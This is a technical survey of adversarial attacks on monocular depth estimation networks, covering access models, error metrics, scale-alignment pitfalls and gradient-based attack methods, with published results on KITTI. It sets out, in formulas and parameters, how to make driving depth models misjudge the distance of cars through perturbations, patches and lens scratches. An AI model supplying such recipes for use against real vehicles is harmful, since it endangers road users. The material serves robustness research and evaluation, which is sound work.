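# Adversarial attacks on monocular depth estimation under white-box and black-box access

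## Depth models and the kinds of access an attacker may have

Monocular depth estimation predicts, from a single image, the distance from the camera to whatever appears at each pixel. The output is a grid of distances called a depth map. Robots, driver-assistance systems and augmented-reality software use depth maps made this way because one camera is cheaper and simpler than a stereo pair or a laser scanner. For about a decade, the predictor has almost always been a neural network, and neural networks that process images are known to be vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes in the input that cause large changes in the output. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for such a change. How the search works depends mostly on what the attacker can find out about the network.

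### Why one image does not fix the depth

A photograph records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a blank wall, which may be 1 or 5 metres away in the same picture. Focal length adds to the ambiguity, since a near object seen through a short lens can look identical to a distant one seen through a long lens. Many scenes fit any given image, so a network has to estimate depth using regularities it learned in training.

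van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, write down two regularities that would work on a road. If an object of true height $H$ appears $h$ pixels tall to a camera with focal length $f$, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{f}{h}H.$$

If instead the object stands on flat ground, the camera sits at height $Y$ above that ground, and the object touches the ground $y$ pixels below the image centre, then

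$$Z = \frac{f}{y}Y.$$

The first formula requires knowing what the object is, while the second requires only flat ground and a camera at a fixed height and tilt. To see which one a network had learned, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street photographs, varied their size and vertical position separately, and recorded the distances predicted by MonoDepth, an early self-supervised depth network. When size and position changed together, the predictions tracked the intended distance. When only position changed, they still tracked it, but with more scatter and a slight overestimate. When only size changed, the predicted distance stayed the same.

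MonoDepth also needed a strong edge where the object met the ground. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road came out as flat road surface. These results cover one network and one camera setup, and newer models may well use a richer mix of cues. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) found that the more recent Depth Anything V2 judged depth order better when an image contained more cues. Still, there is other evidence that depth networks use only part of an image. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019), convolutional networks produced depth maps from a sparse subset of pixels that were about as accurate as those from the full image, and they frequently used some edges but not others.

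Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial patch attacks on monocular depth estimation networks*, argue that this dependence on indirect features makes depth networks so easy to attack. That is probably only part of the explanation, because image classifiers are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack even though they don't have to infer a missing dimension. Learned cues do help explain where an attack should be placed. For example, one earlier attack disguised its pattern as a road marking, and He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, attribute this design to how heavily depth models rely on the road region.

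### Training, scale and data

A supervised network learns from images paired with measured depth, usually from a laser scanner (LiDAR) or a depth camera. Its training loss compares prediction and measurement pixel by pixel. A self-supervised network learns without measured depth, using two views of the same scene from a stereo camera or neighbouring video frames. It predicts a depth map, which the training code uses to warp one view into the other. The loss is the mismatch between the warped image and the real one. When the views come from video, a second network estimates how the camera moved between frames, as Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*.

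A network trained on video alone cannot learn absolute scale, because doubling every depth and the camera's movement gives the same warp and so the same loss. Evaluators therefore usually rescale the network's predictions to match the median of the true depths. Training on stereo pairs avoids this problem if the distance between the two cameras is known.

Metric depth is measured in real units, such as metres. Relative depth is correct only up to an unknown scale $\alpha > 0$, and sometimes an unknown shift $\beta$ as well, so if $D$ is a valid answer, $\alpha D + \beta$ is too. An attack's effect on a relative model therefore can't be expressed as an error in metres until the model's scale is fixed.

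Three datasets recur in the attack literature. KITTI contains driving scenes at 1242 × 375 pixels with sparse LiDAR depth. NYU Depth v2 contains scenes of homes and offices recorded with a Kinect depth camera at 640 × 480 pixels. nuScenes contains 1,000 driving scenes, also with LiDAR, at 1600 × 900 pixels.

### Which models attackers have used

Attacks often target Monodepth2, a self-supervised successor to MonoDepth built on a convolutional network. Liu and colleagues place it before "foundation models", which are large networks trained on data varied enough that one set of weights handles almost any scene. Most newer models use transformers, which relate distant parts of an image more easily than convolutions do. The Depth Anything series is the best-known example. The first version was trained on 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images, and the second used synthetic labels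 instead of real-world ones to train its teacher model. The third, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Depth Anything 3*, accepts any number of views and outperforms the second on single images.

As of November 2026, Depth Anything 3 seems to be the latest model in the series. That month, Jiang and colleagues compared 11 recent architectures, including Depth Anything 3's metric branch, MoGe-3, FoundationGeo and two MetricAnything models, but not Monodepth2.

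Attack papers lag behind current depth models, and a large effect on an old model is weak evidence of the effect on a current one. He et al. (2026) attacked three driving models, Monodepth2, md4all and DCPI-Depth. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose et al. (2025) ran three of their four experiments on a convolutional network from 2016 and the fourth on the small version of Depth Anything V2.

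Current models also make errors without an attack. Jiang and colleagues counted an image as failed when fewer than half its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best of their 18 evaluations failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over seven datasets. Across all 18, about 79% of failures had the shape of the scene right and only the overall scale wrong. Anyone testing an attack therefore also needs the model's prediction on the clean image, to avoid attributing ordinary scale error to the attack.

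### Adversarial examples and what they aim for

Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for the clean image and $y$ for the true depth map. An adversarial example is an altered image

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the attacker chooses $\delta$ to spoil the prediction $f(x^{\text{adv}})$. The bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The depth experiment in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025), for instance, uses $\epsilon = 8/255$. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so each may move by at most 8 steps, which is hard to notice.

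Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, set out the possible goals as optimisation problems. An untargeted attack wants any large error, so it maximises the loss $L$ between prediction and truth:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

A targeted attack aims at a chosen depth $C$ for a chosen object. Let $M$ be a mask equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and let $\odot$ stand for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker then solves

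$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\; C\cdot M + y\odot(1-M)\big).$$

The second argument of $L$ is a forged depth map, with the object moved to depth $C$ and the true depth everywhere else. Minimising the loss pushes the object's predicted depth towards $C$ and the predictions for the rest of the scene towards the true depth. Zhang and colleagues set $C$ to 100 metres and chose cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 metres away.

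A universal attack looks for one $\delta$ that works on many images:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

A universal perturbation usually does less damage per image than one computed for that image, because a single pattern has to work on every image. But the attacker can prepare it in advance and doesn't have to compute anything when a new frame arrives.

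An attack can be both universal and targeted. Yamanaka and colleagues trained patterns for use across many street scenes, some meant to make the model predict a distance of 3 metres and others 150 metres. Other attacks choose only a direction. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pushes predicted distance as high as possible, and He and colleagues choose between "closer" and "farther". Neither attack specifies a target depth, so neither is targeted on the strict definition, although He and colleagues call their optimisation "depth-targeted".

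### What the attacker changes

The budget $\epsilon$ suits changes spread over the whole image. Such changes can be nearly invisible, but the attacker has to alter the digital image between the camera and the network, which is easy in a laboratory but hard in someone else's car.

An adversarial patch gives up invisibility. The attacker may use any colour but only within a small area, which makes it possible to print the pattern and put it in the scene. In Yamanaka and colleagues' formulation, the patch $P$ overwrites a region $R$ of the image after a random transformation $T$:

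$$\hat{x} = x +_{R} T(P).$$

The transformations used to train the patch include changes in brightness and contrast, added noise, rotation by up to 20 degrees and perspective distortion. Training across all of them means the printed patch may still work when the viewing angle and lighting vary. Camouflage attacks apply the same idea to a texture covering an object rather than to a flat patch.

Optical attacks change the light that reaches the camera's sensor. Kusakabe and colleagues project a pattern onto an object, which can brighten its surface but cannot darken it. He and colleagues scratch the lens or its protective cover so that headlights and bright reflections smear into streaks beside the target vehicle. The scratch has no visible effect until a suitable light source appears. It also moves with the camera and affects only that camera, whereas a patch on a wall can affect every camera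 that passes.

These choices greatly change the search dimension, which is the number of values the attacker can adjust. It is 894,627 for the cropped KITTI images that Zhang and colleagues attacked, which have 321 × 929 pixels in three colours. It is 196,608 for Yamanaka and colleagues' 256 × 256 patch, also in three colours. He and colleagues use two scratches, each described by an angle and an offset, so their search dimension is 4.

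### What the attacker can see

With **white-box access**, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and how strongly the loss responds. A single backward pass gives this for all 894,627 values in the example above. Anyone can get white-box access to a model whose weights can be downloaded. The largest Depth Anything 3 network, with 1.15 billion parameters, is available from ByteDance Seed's *Depth Anything 3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its licence forbids commercial use, but that is unlikely to deter an attacker.

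An attacker with **only a substitute model** cannot run the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker usually trains or obtains another depth network, uses its gradients to compute an attack on it, and hopes that the result also fools the target. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers build substitutes from the target's own training set if they can get it, and otherwise from similar data that they collect or synthesise. The depth network in a commercial car is a natural example of such a target, because an outsider can see the car but not the network's weights or depth maps.

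Such a system may be less closed to some attackers than to others. In 2021 a hacker extracted the depth network from his own Tesla and could display its output as a point cloud, according to Electrek's *Hacker shows what Tesla Full Self-Driving's vision depth perception neural net can see*. Cheng and colleagues cite this as evidence that attackers can obtain a car's depth maps. An attacker with that access no longer has to rely on a substitute model alone.

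With **query-only access**, the attacker submits an image and receives only a depth map. One KITTI-sized depth map still contains 465,750 distances, while a classifier returns a label or at most one score per category. The attacker isn't told how the map would respond to a change in the input, so they have to try changes and compare the results. Cheng and colleagues cite the Clipdrop interface and Google's portrait depth service as online services that return depth for an uploaded picture, and they attacked the Google service.

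The Google model may not be an online service. TensorFlow's *Portrait Depth API* (2022) announced what appears to be the same model, which estimates depth from a single portrait. The documentation for its package, *AR Portrait Depth*, states that the model runs on the user's device and uploads nothing. If it is the same model, its weights are already on the attacker's machine, and attacking it through queries is a choice of method rather than a necessity.

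Papers differ in what they call "black-box". Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, use the term only for query attacks and call the substitute setting "grey-box". Zhang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues count both as black-box, which is more convenient here because the attacker lacks the target's gradients in either setting. Some attacks fit neither setting neatly. For example, He and colleagues optimise their scratches by querying a stand-in model offline, without using its gradients, and never access the system in the victim's car.

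The black-box label also describes the attack rather than the model. Kusakabe and colleagues attacked Depth Anything V2 using only the depth maps it returned, although the model is open and they could have computed its gradients. Their result shows that the attack can work without gradients, but not whether a real service would answer that many queries or return its depth maps in full.

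## Choosing a measure of error and a threshold for success

An attack on an image classifier either changes the label or doesn't, so counting successes is easy. A depth model's output shifts gradually, from centimetres to metres, as the attack gets stronger, so there is no natural threshold for success. Cheng and colleagues note this about *BadPart*, whose effect on Monodepth2 grew from 2.4 metres after 10,000 queries to 12.3 metres after 30,000. At 10,000 queries, the attack had succeeded by a threshold of 2 metres but not by one of 10 metres.

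The success rate of a depth attack depends on the threshold researchers choose. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) counts a pixel as affected if its predicted depth changes by at least 10 metres. In one of its tests, the mean change over a vehicle was 8.47 metres, below the threshold, but 23% of the vehicle's pixels were above it. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), which studies attacks on depth estimation from two cameras, sets the threshold for a similar pixel count at 20. These values look like conventions rather than estimates of how much error a car can tolerate.

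Another option is to measure the attack's effect on a downstream task. Cheng, Liang and colleagues report a 93% success rate, which is the share of scenes in which a 3D object detector, working from the depth map, missed a patched car that it had found without the patch. The stereo study also reports a collision rate. Such figures are closer to what matters, but they depend on both the depth model and the downstream software, so a different detector could give a different rate for the same depth error.

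Measuring an attack's success also requires a clean control. When He and colleagues filmed a car with its high beams on, their detector missed the car in every frame from both the scratched camera and the unscratched one. Without the unscratched camera, the attack would have appeared to succeed in every frame.

Reporting the distribution of errors is more useful than reporting a success rate, because readers can apply any threshold to the distribution but can't convert a success rate from one threshold to another.

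### Measures of error

Let $D_p$ be the reference depth at pixel $p$, $\hat D_p$ the predicted depth, and $\Omega$ the set of pixels that have a reference depth. The two most common measures, which *SpatialBench* (2026) defines in the same form, are root mean squared error and absolute relative error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p\in\Omega}(D_p-\hat D_p)^2}, \qquad \text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p\in\Omega}\frac{|D_p-\hat D_p|}{D_p}.$$

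RMSE is in metres and gives extra weight to large errors. AbsRel has no unit and gives extra weight to errors on nearby objects. An error of 6 metres is 0.86 of the true distance for a car at 7 metres, but only 0.12 for one at 50 metres. AbsRel also treats the two directions of attack unequally, because predicted depth can't fall below zero. An attack that makes an object seem closer therefore can't produce a relative error above 1, but an attack that makes it seem farther away can. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem for scale errors by taking logarithms, so that halving and doubling the depth count as equal errors.

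The set $\Omega$ matters because the RMSE excludes errors at pixels outside it. In the KITTI data that Zhang and colleagues used, only about 30% of pixels have a measured depth, so an attack that changes the predicted depth at the other 70% has no effect on the RMSE there.

For attacks on one object, Zhang and colleagues use the mean predicted depth inside the object's mask $M$:

$$\text{MMD} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\hat D_p.$$

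This measure is a depth rather than an error, so it means little without the clean value, which was about 21 metres for their models. It also ignores everything outside the mask. A targeted attack is supposed to leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and checking that requires a second measurement over the remaining pixels.

*BadPart* uses the depth estimation error over the patched region $R$, averaged over $n$ images:

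$$\text{DEE} = \frac{1}{n|R|}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{p\in R}\left(\hat D^{\text{attack}}_{k,p}-\hat D^{\text{ref}}_{k,p}\right).$$

The difference keeps its sign, and some of the weaker attacks in the comparison have negative scores because they made the patch appear closer instead of farther away. Cheng, Liang and colleagues average the absolute difference over the whole target object. If an attack makes half of an object appear 10 metres farther away and the other half 10 metres closer, the signed mean is 0 and the absolute mean is 10 metres. The signed mean suits an attack meant to shift depth in a chosen direction, while the absolute mean is suitable when the attack only has to cause disruption.

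He and colleagues measure the relative error of the target's mean depth, keep the sign, and subtract the error that the model makes without the attack:

$$\Delta\text{RE} = \frac{d_{\text{attack}}-d_{\text{gt}}}{d_{\text{gt}}}-\frac{d_{\text{clean}}-d_{\text{gt}}}{d_{\text{gt}}} = \frac{d_{\text{attack}}-d_{\text{clean}}}{d_{\text{gt}}}.$$

In $\Delta\text{RE}$, the true depth $d_{\text{gt}}$ serves only as the unit of measurement. Subtracting the clean error can change whether an attack counts as a success. At night, Monodepth2 placed clean target vehicles 11.2% too close on average, and the scratch meant to make them appear farther away shifted the prediction by +8.5%, leaving them only 2.7% too close on average. Measured by average signed error against the true depth, the attack improved the model, but $\Delta\text{RE}$ shows the shift that the attacker wanted.

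In a targeted attack, the reference is the attacker's chosen depth map, so a low error means success. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, compute absolute relative error against a target such as the clean prediction multiplied by 1.1. With their smallest perturbation budget, they came within about 3% of targets 10% closer or farther than the clean prediction. To judge that figure, a reader needs the error without an attack, which is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, for the farther target and 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, for the closer one. The attack removed roughly two thirds of that error or a little more.

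### What to compare the attacked prediction with

An error measured against ground truth includes the mistakes a model makes without any attack. Zhang and colleagues' four models had a clean RMSE between 4.2 and 4.7 metres. Zhang and colleagues also express attacked errors as multiples of the clean error, up to 10.1 times. This multiple depends on the model's clean accuracy, so the same attacked RMSE would give twice the multiple on a model with half the clean error.

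Using the clean prediction as the reference removes most of that problem. Cheng, Liang and colleagues compare the predicted depth of a car with and without the patch in the same scene, so any error common to both predictions cancels. The difference still includes the effect of covering part of the car with anything, since even a harmless sticker might shift the prediction a little.

*BadPart* isolates the effect of the optimised pattern by comparing each attacked image with the same image carrying a plain black patch in the same place. However, the black patch may itself disturb the model. One weak attack scored 0.05 metres on Monodepth2, so its pattern did no better than a black patch, but the model may still have got the depth of the patched area wrong.

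He and colleagues handle the same issue with random scratches. At night these changed Monodepth2's prediction by −7.8% on average, about a quarter of the −29.1% change from scratches optimised to make the vehicle appear closer. Reporting both numbers is better than subtracting one from the other because it shows the total effect and how much of it a random scratch could have caused.

Outdoors there may be no ground truth and no way to photograph a moving scene twice, so for their physical tests He and colleagues mounted a second, unscratched camera about 3 centimetres from the first and used its prediction as the reference. Because two cameras never agree perfectly, the team also recorded with clean covers on both. By day the two predictions differed by no more than about 1.5% on average. At night the offset was −3.3% for one model and −5.7% for the other, probably because each camera saw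 the headlights from a slightly different angle. The team set a band around this offset, as wide as the normal frame-to-frame variation, and attributed shifts outside it to the scratch. This threshold is better founded than a round number of metres for deciding whether an effect is real, but it does not show whether the effect is dangerous.

For most tests, the clean prediction is the best main reference. Ground truth is also worth reporting, because readers learn little about the model from an attack on a prediction that was already badly wrong.

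### A worked example

Suppose a car covers 2% of an image and stands 10 metres away. An attack makes the model predict 80 metres for every pixel of the car and leaves its exact predictions for all other pixels unchanged. The following figures all describe this result, assuming that every pixel has a reference depth.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean predicted depth inside the car's mask | 80 m |
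| Mean error over the car | 70 m |
| Relative error over the car | 7 |
| RMSE over the whole image | 9.9 m |
| Mean absolute error over the whole image | 1.4 m |
| AbsRel over the whole image | 0.14 |
| Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the truth | 98% |

If the prediction is wrong by 70 metres over 2% of the image, where the true depth is 10 metres, and correct elsewhere, the RMSE is $\sqrt{0.02\times70^2}\approx9.9$ metres and the AbsRel is $0.02\times7=0.14$. In general, an error of $e$ metres over a share $a$ of the image, with no error elsewhere, gives an RMSE of $e\sqrt a$ and a mean absolute error of $ea$.

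An RMSE of 9.9 metres could also come from an error of 9.9 metres at every pixel, which would be a very different failure. An AbsRel of 0.14 is about what several current models score without any attack. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the metric AbsRel of 18 evaluations ranged from 0.126 to 0.295. The average error can therefore be unremarkable even when a car has vanished. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) allows each of its measures to cover either the object of interest or the full scene, and an attack on one object needs to be measured at least over that object.

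The same arithmetic converts patch errors to whole-image errors. The white-box attack in *BadPart* caused a mean error of 91.0 metres on Monodepth2 with a patch covering 2% of the image. If nothing outside the patch changed, that would be a whole-image RMSE of about 13 metres. Zhang and colleagues' largest error, 42.3 metres, is already a whole-image RMSE, so it represents much more total damage than the 91.0 metres in *BadPart*.

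### How scale alignment can hide an attack

Evaluators who rescale predictions to the true depths usually multiply each depth map by the median of the ratios between true and predicted depth, or else by the ratio of the two medians. Taking the first version,

$$s=\operatorname*{median}_{p\in\Omega}\left(\frac{D_p}{\hat D_p}\right), \qquad \hat D_p \leftarrow s\,\hat D_p.$$

If an attack multiplies every predicted depth by 1.1, the alignment factor falls from $s$ to $s/1.1$. The aligned prediction is then $(s/1.1)\times1.1\,\hat D_p=s\,\hat D_p$, the same as before the attack, so no measure computed after alignment changes. If the clean prediction was perfect, a car at 10 metres now appears at 11 metres, and AbsRel is 0.10 without alignment but 0 with it.

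Wong and colleagues carried out this attack with rescalings of 5% and 10%, and later up to 30%. They chose the version of Monodepth2 trained on stereo pairs because it predicts depth in metres, which they needed to study changes of scale.

Alignment with both a scale and a shift hides even more, including an attack that adds 5 metres to every pixel. In their survey, Liu and colleagues apply this alignment even to models that predict depth in metres, to compare only the shape of the depth maps. That is reasonable for ranking models by structure but unsuitable for measuring attacks. *UniMetric* (2026) instead leaves scale uncorrected, so scale errors affect every score.

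Median alignment doesn't hide the attack on the car in the worked example, because 98% of the ratios are still 1. But with a large local attack, it can shift the error to pixels the attack didn't change. If an attack doubles the depth of 60% of the pixels in a perfect prediction, the median ratio becomes 0.5. After alignment, the attacked pixels match the true depth, and the untouched 40% appear at half their true depth.

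Even without alignment, $\delta_1$, the share of pixels predicted within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, would not detect a uniform 10% change to an accurate prediction, because every pixel would stay within that limit. *SpatialBench* reports scores at tighter limits of 1.03, 1.05 and 1.10, and the first two would detect the change if computed without alignment.

If a model has no fixed scale, its predictions must still be aligned with the true depths. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018), which introduced Monodepth2, warns that using a separate scale factor for each image hides unstable scale, and uses a single factor for the whole test set instead. *Full Surround Monodepth from Multiple Cameras* (2021) shares one factor among all the cameras on a car, which would expose an attack that rescales the depths from only one of them. But both methods can miss an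 attack if the tester computes the factor from attacked images. If a universal attack increased every predicted depth by 10%, the shared factor would shift to cancel the change.

The solution is to compute the scale factor from clean predictions and keep it fixed. He and colleagues do this for DCPI-Depth, whose scale is ambiguous. They divide the median LiDAR depth around the target by the median clean prediction there, then multiply both the clean and the attacked depth maps by this ratio.

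Whether a pure change of scale should count as an error for such a model depends on how the model is used. A system that calibrates scale only once would carry the error into anything that uses its distances, but one that re-estimates scale from another sensor in every frame might cancel it. The scene-perturbation study avoids the question by not comparing predictions across perturbed scenes for models that leave scale and shift unknown.

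### Output ceilings

A model may have a maximum output depth, and an evaluation may impose its own limit. *MonoPCC* (2024), following earlier work, caps KITTI depth maps at 80 metres before scoring them. Under that cap, predictions of 80 metres and 200 metres for the car in the worked example both give an error of 70 metres.

The attack results also show signs of a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues aimed at 100 metres, but the highest mean depth they reached for any model was 79.8 metres. That model may have been close to the largest depth it could predict, so the 20-metre gap doesn't necessarily mean the attack was weak.

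In *BadPart*, white-box patches covering 1% of the image caused errors of 89.2, 89.5 and 90.1 metres on three models. Tripling the patch area raised the error on Monodepth2 only from 89.2 to 91.4 metres. A maximum output of 100 metres and a prediction of roughly 10 metres for the black patch would explain these numbers, but this is an inference from the results.

Strong and weak attacks get similar results near a ceiling. With the 1% patch on Monodepth2, *BadPart* reached 79.3 metres, a random search 56.8 and the white-box attack 89.2. With the 3% patch, the same three methods reached 91.1, 89.0 and 91.4 metres, which taken alone would suggest that gradients hardly matter. Comparisons between attacks are therefore more informative with a small patch or a tight budget, where none of them has reached the ceiling.

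An object's starting distance also limits how far an attack can shift it. If the model's maximum depth is 80 metres, an attack can push a car at 10 metres away by up to 70 metres, but a car at 50 metres by only 30. It can pull the first car closer by at most 10 metres. One remedy is to report the shift as a share of the largest shift possible, which is $(d_{\text{attack}}-d_{\text{clean}})/(d_{\text{max}}-d_{\text{clean}})$ for an attack that pushes objects away. A tester with the weights can usually find $d_{\text{max}}$ in the model's code. A tester with query-only access can use the largest depth returned over many ordinary images as a lower bound on $d_{\text{max}}$.

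### What a reported figure needs beside it

He and colleagues set their own physical shifts of 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night beside figures of 10.1, 10.4 and 2.7 metres from three earlier attacks. They treat this as an order-of-magnitude comparison only, because the models, physical setups and ways of averaging all differed. A closer comparison requires each result to come with its reference, its alignment method and any known ceiling, as well as the following:

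- Access to the target, and the model whose gradients the attacker used, if any. The white-box attack in *BadPart* is a helpful baseline because it uses the same optimiser as the query attack, but with true gradients.
- The perturbation budget and its scale. Zhang and colleagues' default is 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Wong and colleagues' largest is 0.02, which is only about 5 on that scale if their pixel values run from 0 to 1.
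- The attacked area, in pixels and as a share of something specific. An 80 × 80 patch covers 2.0% of a 320 × 1024 input but 1.3% of a 384 × 1280 one, and *BadPart* uses both input sizes. Cheng, Liang and colleagues instead give their smallest patch as one ninth of a vehicle's rear, so its share of the image changes with distance.
- The number of queries, counted as images submitted. He and colleagues allow 100 evaluations per attack, but each one scores a scratch on a sequence of 3 to 20 frames, so the true count is between 300 and 2,000.
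- The number of images used to build the attack and the number used to score it, with any overlap. When He and colleagues tested scratches on unseen scenes and vehicles, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their original effect, depending on the model and conditions.
- The threshold, if there is a success rate, and whether it applies to a pixel, an object or an image. The rate at which clean images cross the same threshold belongs here too.

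A full entry for one of the *BadPart* results would include a mean signed error of 89.75 metres over the patch, relative to a black patch. It would also note that the result has no success threshold and that the largest possible error is probably close to this result. The entry would then describe the attack, which had query-only access to Monodepth2 and a limit of one million queries. The attack used an 80 × 80 patch with unrestricted colours, placed at the image centre and covering 2% of the input. Finally, the entry would list the KITTI scenes used, with 100 for training, 5 for validation and 100 unseen scenes for testing.

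## White-box attacks on the whole image

The simplest white-box attack computes the gradient of a depth network's error once and alters the whole image in a single step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers, and adapting them to depth estimation mainly requires a different loss.

### From one gradient step to many

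A simple loss for depth is the squared error over the pixels that have a reference depth:

$$L(f(x),y)=\sum_{p\in\Omega}\big(f_p(x)-y_p\big)^2, \qquad g=\nabla_x L=2\sum_{p\in\Omega}\big(f_p(x)-y_p\big)\nabla_x f_p(x).$$

Here $f_p(x)$ is the predicted depth at pixel $p$, and the gradient $g$ contains one slope for each colour value in the image. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta\cdot g$. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, this product is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

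$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

The expected rise in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. For the cropped KITTI images that Zhang and colleagues attacked, this sum has 894,627 terms, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

The estimate is only reliable close to the original image. By the time every value has moved 16 steps out of 255, many of the slopes may have shrunk or changed sign. The iterated method (I-FGSM) therefore starts at $x_0=x$, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient again:

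$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\}.$$

The clip operation sets any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. Zhang and colleagues used $\epsilon=16$ and $\alpha=1$ with 20 steps, so a pixel could reach the limit in 16 steps and have four left for corrections.

The direction of the gradient can swing back and forth between steps. The momentum method (MI-FGSM) smooths it by keeping a running total:

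$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\}.$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every gradient the same weight, regardless of its size. With $\mu=1$, which Zhang and colleagues chose, early gradients count as much as recent ones. The running total can carry the attack past a poor local maximum, but it also slows the attack's response when the gradient changes.

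Most recent papers use projected gradient descent (PGD). After each step, PGD moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. When the budget limits each colour value separately, this is the same as clipping, so PGD with sign steps has the same update as I-FGSM. Unlike I-FGSM, PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image.

The random start matters if the tester uses the clean prediction as the reference. At the clean image, $f_p(x)-y_p$ is zero at every pixel, so the gradient of the squared error is also zero. I-FGSM would never leave its starting point, and the tester might mistake the unchanged depth map for robustness. Adding a little random noise to the starting image avoids this.

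Rounding can also affect the result, because ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for 50 steps with a budget of 8/255, then rounded the attacked images, saved them as PNG files and reloaded them before scoring. Rounding matters most at small budgets. The smallest budget Wong and colleagues tested is 0.002. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale, and rounding would erase every change except those right at the limit.

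### Aiming at one car

To turn any of these methods into a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the forged depth map $y'$, in which only the masked car has a new depth, and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it. The iterated version is then

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y')\big)\big\}.$$

Suppose the model correctly places a car at 20 metres and the attacker sets a target of 100 metres. In the formula for the gradient, the difference between prediction and target is −80 at each pixel of the car and close to zero everywhere else. The first step therefore serves almost entirely to increase the car's predicted depth. If this also shifts the predicted depth of the road, the differences there grow, and later steps begin to correct them. The mask applies only to the depth map, so the attacker can alter any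 pixel in the image, including those far from the car.

The correction works only at pixels where the forged map has a value. KITTI's LiDAR depth is sparse, so a forged map built from it leaves most of the background unconstrained. Wong and colleagues avoid this by building their targets from the model's prediction on the clean image, which covers every pixel.

### Four networks on KITTI

Zhang and colleagues published an early systematic study of these attacks in 2020. They note that Hu and Okatani had already used I-FGSM on indoor depth networks but had not tried to control the depth of a particular object. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks with similar decoders and different convolutional encoders, then attacked all 6,852 images in the KITTI validation set. For the targeted attacks, they outlined objects with an object detector and always tried to make the network predict a depth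 of 100 metres for them.

The table gives their white-box results in metres. The first four columns of figures are the RMSE over the whole image, and the last three are the mean predicted depth of the masked objects.

| Encoder | Clean RMSE | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Clean object depth | Targeted FGSM | Targeted MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 | 32.37 | 20.76 | 23.51 | 72.35 |
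| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 11.50 | 37.40 | 36.23 | 20.57 | 24.63 | 76.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 | 38.37 | 20.82 | 25.27 | 79.78 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.70 | 12.54 | 25.25 | 24.52 | 21.34 | 31.14 | 56.65 |

The iterated attack raised ResNet-50's error from 4.17 to 42.27 metres, while a single step with the same budget raised it only to 11.58. The gap is even wider for targeted attacks. One step changed the predicted depth of the masked objects by 3 to 10 metres, while 20 steps with momentum raised it from about 21 metres to nearly 80 on ResNet-50. Reaching a chosen depth takes repeated correction, but a single imprecise step can be enough to make a prediction worse.

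A one-step test can also rank networks in the wrong order. ResNet-101 is the most vulnerable of the four networks under FGSM, with an error of 12.54 metres, but it is clearly the least vulnerable under either iterated method.

Momentum made little difference when the attacker had the target model's gradients. It slightly reduced the error in the untargeted attacks and moved the masked objects less than 2 metres farther in the targeted ones. Momentum is mainly useful in transfer attacks.

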